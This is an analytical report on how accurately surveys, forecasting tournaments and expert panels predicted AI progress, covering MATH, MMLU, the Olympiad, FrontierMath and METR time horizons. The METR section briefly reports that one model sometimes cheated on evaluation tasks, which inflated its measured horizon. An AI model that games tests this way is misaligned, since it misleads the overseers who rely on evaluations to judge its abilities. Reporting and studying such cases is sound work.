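| Long-unsolved math problem | 2050 | Probably met (human input in doubt) | Smithsonian Magazine; Torres |
| Angry Birds | About 2025–2028 | Unresolved | Asterisk, unmet in 2023 |
| StarCraft II from video | By 2028 | Unresolved | AlphaStar, 2019 |
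| Top 40 song | About 2028–2030 | Unresolved | Billboard download chart, 2025 |
| Fold laundry | About 2028–2030 | Unresolved | Dyna Robotics, 2025 |
| Bestselling story | About 2030 | Unresolved | Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | About 2030–2033 | Unresolved | Asterisk, unmet in 2023 |
| Go with few training games | About 2030–2033 | Unresolved | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| Wire a house | 2040 | Probably unmet | Difficulty of the task as worded |

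Judging by the chart's order, none of the ten tasks that AI has met or probably met had a 50% year before 2026. But hardly any task on the list could have been late yet, so it is better to compare the total number met with the number expected. If every curve were exponential, respondents would have expected AI to meet about four or five of these eighteen tasks by now. The number they expected may be a little higher, because disagreement among respondents tends to raise the early part of a pooled curve.

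AI has clearly reached four of the tasks, which is about the total the survey forecast. If the probable cases also count, it has reached about twice as many as expected. Whether most of those cases count depends on a single phrase in the task's wording, such as "without more input," so two careful graders could disagree about whether the survey was too cautious overall. The outcomes are also closely linked, because better language models helped with nearly all the mathematics and software tasks.

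### Which tasks came early

The forecasts were more clearly wrong about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks than about the total achieved. Respondents in 2023 expected robots to fold laundry before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, patch a security flaw or write a machine-learning paper. By the end of 2025, AI had matched the Putnam entrants and patched security flaws, and had a fair claim to writing a machine-learning paper, while laundry robots were still slower than shop staff. The 2016 medians were even further off. Asterisk lists them as mid-2021 for laundry and 2066 for publishable theorems, which puts laundry more than 44 years earlier, an order that now looks wrong.

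Many of the early tasks have answers that a computer can check. Lean can check a proof, a test can show whether a security patch stops the attack, and a fine-tuned model gets a score. A lab can therefore train a model by trial and error on an enormous number of attempts, with little human judgment. Yudkowsky, in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything "you can definitely test." Respondents may have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, which would put a Millennium problem near the end.

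The same idea helps to explain why the running robot came early. A computer can simulate legs on a road fairly well, and performance is measured by speed, so a robot can practice for years of simulated time before its first real race. Cloth is much harder to simulate because it bends and bunches in so many ways. The distinction between digital and physical tasks is therefore real but too coarse, since robots have done best at tasks that repeat one movement and worst at those that involve handling varied objects.

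Games look like an exception, since they are all scored automatically. The Go task limits the number of training games, which removes the advantage of trial and error, so it may be difficult. Angry Birds and StarCraft have no such limit. AI labs can earn far more from software and research than from a mobile game, and after AI had won at Go and poker, another victory over human players would have brought less attention. Lack of interest is a plausible reason for the missing results, but only a serious attempt could rule out that the games are harder than they look.

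The median respondent in 2016 thought that a machine that folds laundry as fast as a person would be feasible by 2021, but companies were still trying to build one in 2025. Lack of interest doesn't explain the delay, because several well-funded companies have used laundry folding to showcase their robots, and such a machine would have obvious buyers.

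## Forecasting tournaments: superforecasters against subject experts

Tournament forecasters have more time to think than survey respondents and more to gain from being right. Even so, forecasters in two well-documented contests from 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated how well AI systems would score on the main language benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning research group at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks. MATH, which his group had released, consists of problems from mathematics contests. A system has to produce each answer rather than choose from a list, so guessing earns almost nothing, and it can't use a calculator. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos, and adversarial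 CIFAR-10 tests whether it can identify small pictures subtly altered to fool it.

Steinhardt recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions (*AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the best score any system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years.

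| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, where the results fell far out in the tails of their distributions. The other two results were less surprising, and the forecasters overestimated progress on the altered pictures.

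Google published the MATH result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The forecasters still made a mistake by giving almost no weight to a jump of that size, but the score on a single date can depend heavily on when one company publishes. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised by how high their forecast for 2025 was, at just over 50%, but Minerva reached that score three years early.

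Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters had been careless or badly equipped. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the MMLU result outside his 90% range. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without the limit. Minerva's score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so these forecasters had also expected slower progress.

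Steinhardt suspected that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had no recorded forecasts from such researchers to test his suspicion, and he changed his view somewhat after the next round.

By June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6% and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, both from versions of GPT-4. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* that the MATH result fell within the range of Hypermind's new forecasts, made the previous summer, but that its MMLU forecast was again far too low. He had publicly called Hypermind's MMLU median of 72.5% too low in July 2022, because combining the methods of two existing models should already give about 74%. His own forecasts were much better, with the results falling at his 41st percentile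 for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better still. People who followed the field closely could therefore make useful forecasts a year ahead, at least for these two benchmarks.

The 69.6% also depended on the question's rules. The paper that reported it also described a method that scored about ten points higher but used training data the question did not allow. Within two months of the deadline, researchers reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 run code. One of the question's designers said this should not count, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

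### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had superforecasters and subject experts forecast the same questions and argue about them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June through October 2022, with 169 participants. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers appear to be swapped, because Hadshar's companion post on AI risk lists answers from 88 superforecasters. The experts specialized in AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and other large-scale risks.

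Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team could read another team's arguments. For numerical questions, participants gave a median and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. Each team also wrote up the main reasons for its members' forecasts.

The organizers paid for accuracy on questions they could check within a few years, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about 2050 or 2100, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more if they came close. This gives people a reason to think carefully now, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which may be wrong. The results below concern only questions with known answers.

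*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion. The spread of the superforecasters' median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants describe writing to anonymous teammates and waiting more than a week for a reply. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unconventional ideas.

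The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about advanced AI. Few AI specialists answered some of the questions, and Hadshar reports only nine answers from them on when advanced AI would arrive. Any advantage the experts had in predicting AI may therefore not extend to the thousands of conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed.

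### What each group expected of AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. Three concern benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer multiple-choice questions about long passages. The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

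| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The widely quoted 9.7% is the average of the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results: (9.3 + 7.2 + 20.1 + 2.3) / 4. It is not their probability of all four happening, which would be at most 2.3%, the lowest of the four, if their forecasts were consistent.

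The 9.7% should be compared with about 50%, not 100%. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of the result presumably means the chance of a score at least that high. A calibrated forecaster's results would sometimes fall in the upper part of the forecast range and sometimes in the lower part, so these probabilities would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that, the superforecasters much further than the experts.

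The MATH forecasts were too low even though participants learned of Minerva's jump during the tournament. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score, apparently because they had missed that result. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the failed Hypermind predictions as "a warning to not underestimate future progress," but the group's final forecast was still too low.

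In 2023, before the outcomes were known, Steinhardt used newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the results and ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters. The institute's grading produced the same ranking on these benchmarks. Participants also underestimated spending on AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that their forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already inaccurate before that date. The forecast must have been too low, because the record cost can only rise.

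### Gold at the Olympiad

The forecasts were furthest off on the Math Olympiad. The superforecasters' median date for an AI reaching a gold-medal score was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but Google and OpenAI both did it in July 2025. Each company's experimental model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that official graders marked Google's answers. About 10% of the 630 human contestants also reached a gold-medal score, according to Newser's *Teens Outsmart AI at Math Olympiad* (2025).

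The milestone fell in 2025 partly by luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The models scored just enough for gold, so one more hard problem could have delayed the milestone until the 2026 contest. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability for 2025 would then have looked less wrong, but their median forecast would still have been nine years late.

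Forecasts had moved much closer to the actual date by the time of the contest. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), which opened in August 2024, had a median forecast of December 2025. This forecast almost certainly predates the contest, because it gave a 25% chance to dates before the end of June 2025. It came from only 21 forecasters and concerned public models, a stricter condition than the experimental systems met in July. Still, it suggests that the 2022 forecasters mainly lacked information about what was coming, since a small crowd with more recent information expected a gold medal soon.

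### Four questions or one

The superforecasters' four bad misses are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because better language models contributed to all four results. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the outcomes were linked. One way to illustrate this is to calculate how often a calibrated group's average over four questions would be as low as it was here. For a calibrated group, each result is equally likely to fall anywhere in its forecast distribution.

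| How the four outcomes are linked | Chance of an average of 9.7% or less | Chance of an average of 24.6% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 4% |
| One development decides all four | 10% | 25% |

If the four outcomes were independent, bad luck could hardly explain the superforecasters' result, and even the experts' result would look poor. If a single development decided all four, the experts' result would be unremarkable and the superforecasters' could easily be chance. The outcomes were in fact partly related. A model that reads long passages well can't necessarily write a mathematical proof, but the same companies were improving both abilities by training larger models with more computing power.

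The comparison between the groups has the same weakness. The experts gave higher probabilities on all four questions, but a single belief, that language models would keep improving quickly, could explain all four. That belief turned out to be right and deserves some credit, but it is weaker evidence of skill than four separate insights would be. The grading also doesn't test whether the experts would do better at predicting a slowdown.

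### Parity across all subjects

The experts led on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and this difference was not statistically significant.

Climate technology shows why the AI results may not generalize. The institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with what happened:

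| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both climate technology questions, as they had with AI, but this time their optimism made them less accurate. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study, which gave them an advantage only when progress was fast. The superforecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't assuming that every technology would advance slowly.

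Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly. Assuming no change works well for such questions, but it would have been a very poor way to forecast MATH scores.

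Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The combined forecasts may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. A sample of educated non-specialists scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Participants who did well on these short-range questions did not hold distinctive views about long-range risks.

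### A threshold crossed within months

Forecasters in a later study also placed an AI result years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants predicted that AI would first match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

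Participants had to estimate two unknown numbers, the future AI score and the virologists' score. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the organizers ran the study that set the human baseline after seeing the forecasts. A participant could have judged AI progress well and still given a late date by overestimating the virologists' score. As with the survey's Python task, some of the error may have come from misjudging the present rather than the future.

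Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned its 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

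| Success rate on the core tasks | All forecasters (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Virologists (median) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference between the groups. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, though there were too few forecasters to rule out chance. On the tournament's AI questions, however, the superforecasters had done worse than the experts.

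The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A model can answer test questions as well as a specialist without making a beginner competent at practical work, which also depends on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how soon models would do well on tests and overestimated how much those abilities would help people in practice. But one trial can't establish a general pattern, particularly since it used models from mid-2025.

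### How Metaculus does on AI

Metaculus has a broader forecasting record, covering many AI questions besides benchmark scores. In its analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. Both beat the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by assigning every question a 50% chance.

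Critics had described the community's performance as near chance. Metaculus replied that a score can be close to 0.25 because the questions are uncertain, even if the forecasters are good. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster states exactly that, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.21 for one with a 70% chance. Metaculus simulated the outcomes assuming the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and nearly a quarter of the simulations scored worse than 0.207. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, although 64 questions are too few to confirm it.

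On 88 questions with numerical answers, the community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The score is the average of the Brier scores for every possible cutoff ("will the answer be below 10?", "below 11?" and so on), so lower is again better. An even spread is a fairly weak baseline, since almost anyone who knows the current value could improve on it.

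The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared 56 AI questions with all 1,373 yes-or-no questions in his Metaculus data to find out whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Asterisk reports his results as an improvement over Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from past frequency alone. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For example, an event that hasn't happened in any of the past eight years gets a 10% chance this year.

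Metaculus beat the rule by 0.88 points on AI questions and by 1.25 points on all questions. The AI improvement was therefore about 70% as large as the overall one, rather than about half, as Alexander describes it. The gap may exist because Metaculus asks harder questions about AI or because its users know less about AI than about other subjects, as Alexander acknowledges. The result also depends on the rule, because forecasters have less room to improve on it when past frequency is already a good guide.

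The AI category also includes questions about laws, export bans and company funding, which someone could forecast well while misjudging the technology. An earlier review by Charles Dillon, completed before Minerva and ChatGPT, found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had been too optimistic about AI progress. A better test of whether AI is unusually hard to predict would compare capability questions with questions from other fields that have similar time spans and similarly uncertain outcomes.

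## Yearly benchmark forecasts and the standing expert panel

People who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 did much better than the tournament forecasters who had failed to predict the jump in MATH scores in 2022. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited the public to predict the best scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and several signs of AI's wider effects. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the answers of all 421 respondents a year later.

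AI Digest recruited participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not typical AI researchers. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the pooled forecast in the 2023 survey of conference authors was 2047. Three-quarters gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

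### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The last column of this table shows the gain the median respondent expected divided by the gain that occurred. A value of 1 would be a perfect forecast, and a lower value is an underestimate.

| Question | What it measures | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
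| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from Python software projects | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard math problems with answers a computer can check | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
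| Public concern | Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7–9 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code each system starts with, and 1 matches the level human experts reached. The result of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google tested on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks two newer models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was a little too low. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the highest average the problems allow, apparently because they had not considered the limit.

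OSWorld scores from different points in the year are not fully comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It then raised the result to 72.6%, which roughly doubled the forecast's error.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time if people are calibrated. On the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the result averaged 81%, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, it was only 58%. Respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty about benchmarks reasonably well, but this evidence rests on only five outcomes, because the more than one hundred intervals for each question were all checked against the same result.

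### Old starting figures and missing trends

The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast is partly a coincidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. The combined forecast was closer to the result than either of these medians.

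The later group also started from a misleading figure. The score of about 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the survey used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7%.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, even though an outdated starting figure should have made them too low. The survey listed the best score as 55% for several weeks before the organizers updated it, although o3 had already reached 71.7%. Respondents expected labs to work hard on a benchmark they advertise, and some argued that scores usually rise quickly toward the maximum once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly sound and is puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%, since the many models it has tested have together solved 87% of the problems.

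The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the tasks looked hard but did not extend the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at these tasks suggests that a model could help with cyberattacks.

The revenue forecast mattered most because it was wrong by almost half. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Applying the same predicted growth to the newer figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

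Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, but this explains less. Of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly used annualized revenue and two clearly used the yearly total. The other 22 gave reasons too vague to classify.

Respondents seem to have picked small round numbers, such as 1% or 2%, for public concern. A few predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to get much more attention than they did.

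The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Respondents doubted that a model could give a novice much practical help in making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on each question would have earned, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.

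### Why short and long timelines scored alike

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a scale where higher is better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

The two groups disagree partly about what benchmark scores mean. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is decades away, because a high score may be weak evidence that a system can do the messy work that makes up most jobs. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example of this view, and contrasts him with the forecaster Eli Lifland, who has shorter timelines. The 2025 results did not consistently favor either group, as bold forecasters did better on Cybench but worse on SWE-bench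 Verified.

Staff at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario of very rapid progress, had similarly mixed results. In the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that three colleagues placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench and public concern, but each overestimated progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Lifland stayed off the public ranking because he was deciding how to settle the questions.

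He also suggests that, on a naive reading, the accurate benchmark forecasts mean AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The two groups' similar scores undercut this inference, because if people with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, the results can't show whose date is right.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, while the Forecasting Research Institute selected the experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and often explained their answers in writing.

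Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress overall, and the public expected considerably less. On FrontierMath, for example, the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%, only nine points above the 2025 result.

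Individual experts disagreed much more than these groups did. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and 49% to the uncertainty each person expressed. A median therefore gives little idea of what any particular panelist believes.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave AI's likely impact by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents changed their rating by less than one point.

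### Five problems out of fifteen

In the fourth round, held in November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost immediately, scoring 33% according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

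The benchmark's problems change over time, and the 33% score is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. A later model could score lower on a newer set without being any worse at programming. The institute says the question will still resolve to at least 33%, which suggests that the best score on any set counts. That rule makes a high result more likely, because labs have several chances to get a high score by luck.

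The set was also very small, with only 15 hard problems according to a reader's comment below the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time.

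Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but the jump from one problem to five exaggerates how much AI had improved. Other models had already solved three problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two. Panelists also had almost nothing to extrapolate from, since they couldn't tell from a score of one in 15 how fast scores would rise.

### Millennium problems and AGI

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about a year after the panel's first results appeared.

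The disagreement over how much Alpöge contributed doesn't matter for this question, which requires only substantial help from AI. The 60% forecast was on the right side of 50%, and the experts who gave less than 30% will score badly. But we can infer little from a 2040 forecast about how likely the experts thought a solution was by 2026. If they thought a solution equally likely in any year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by the end of 2026, though one early solution is weak evidence against such a forecast.

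In spring 2026 the panel also forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Unlike the conference survey's HLMI, it does not have to do physical work.

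The institute asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates gives an overall probability of 50% by about 2057.

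Panelists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. (An earlier question about progress scenarios likewise asked for the panel's future verdict, and the institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities.)

### METR's time horizon

The panel's most closely watched short-term question is about the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then finds the task length at which a model would succeed with a given probability. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours is expected to succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

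For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the human time *t*. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the time at which (*t*/*h*)^*b* equals one quarter. If *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

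METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that these hours measure the work of skilled people who were new to each task, like recent hires, rather than that of experienced employees. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The probability hides large differences between tasks of the same length. Of the tasks around two hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

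### What the panel predicted and what METR measured

When the eighth round opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was about five-sixths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

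Later models very probably passed 3.4 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with those tasks, though it judged the advance roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 performed substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results.

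METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The work week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's 3.4 hours.

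METR added much longer tasks for this update because its old set had become too easy. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, the result for a strong model depends heavily on how METR treats individual attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, sometimes cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

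The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would lengthen or shorten all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Forecasting questions about the doubling time are therefore safer than questions about a number of hours.

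Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The panel's question falls in the harder range, so the similar difficulty of 2- to 30-minute tasks can't explain the quick rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours.

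### From test tasks to real work

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon could give a poor idea of how useful AI is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

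The comparison probably overstates the gap, because an 80% standard is very demanding for real work. If a fifth of the short requests that staff make are impossible or badly explained, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation from an index of other benchmarks, not a METR measurement. But these problems alone probably don't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. METR's own results also suggest a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

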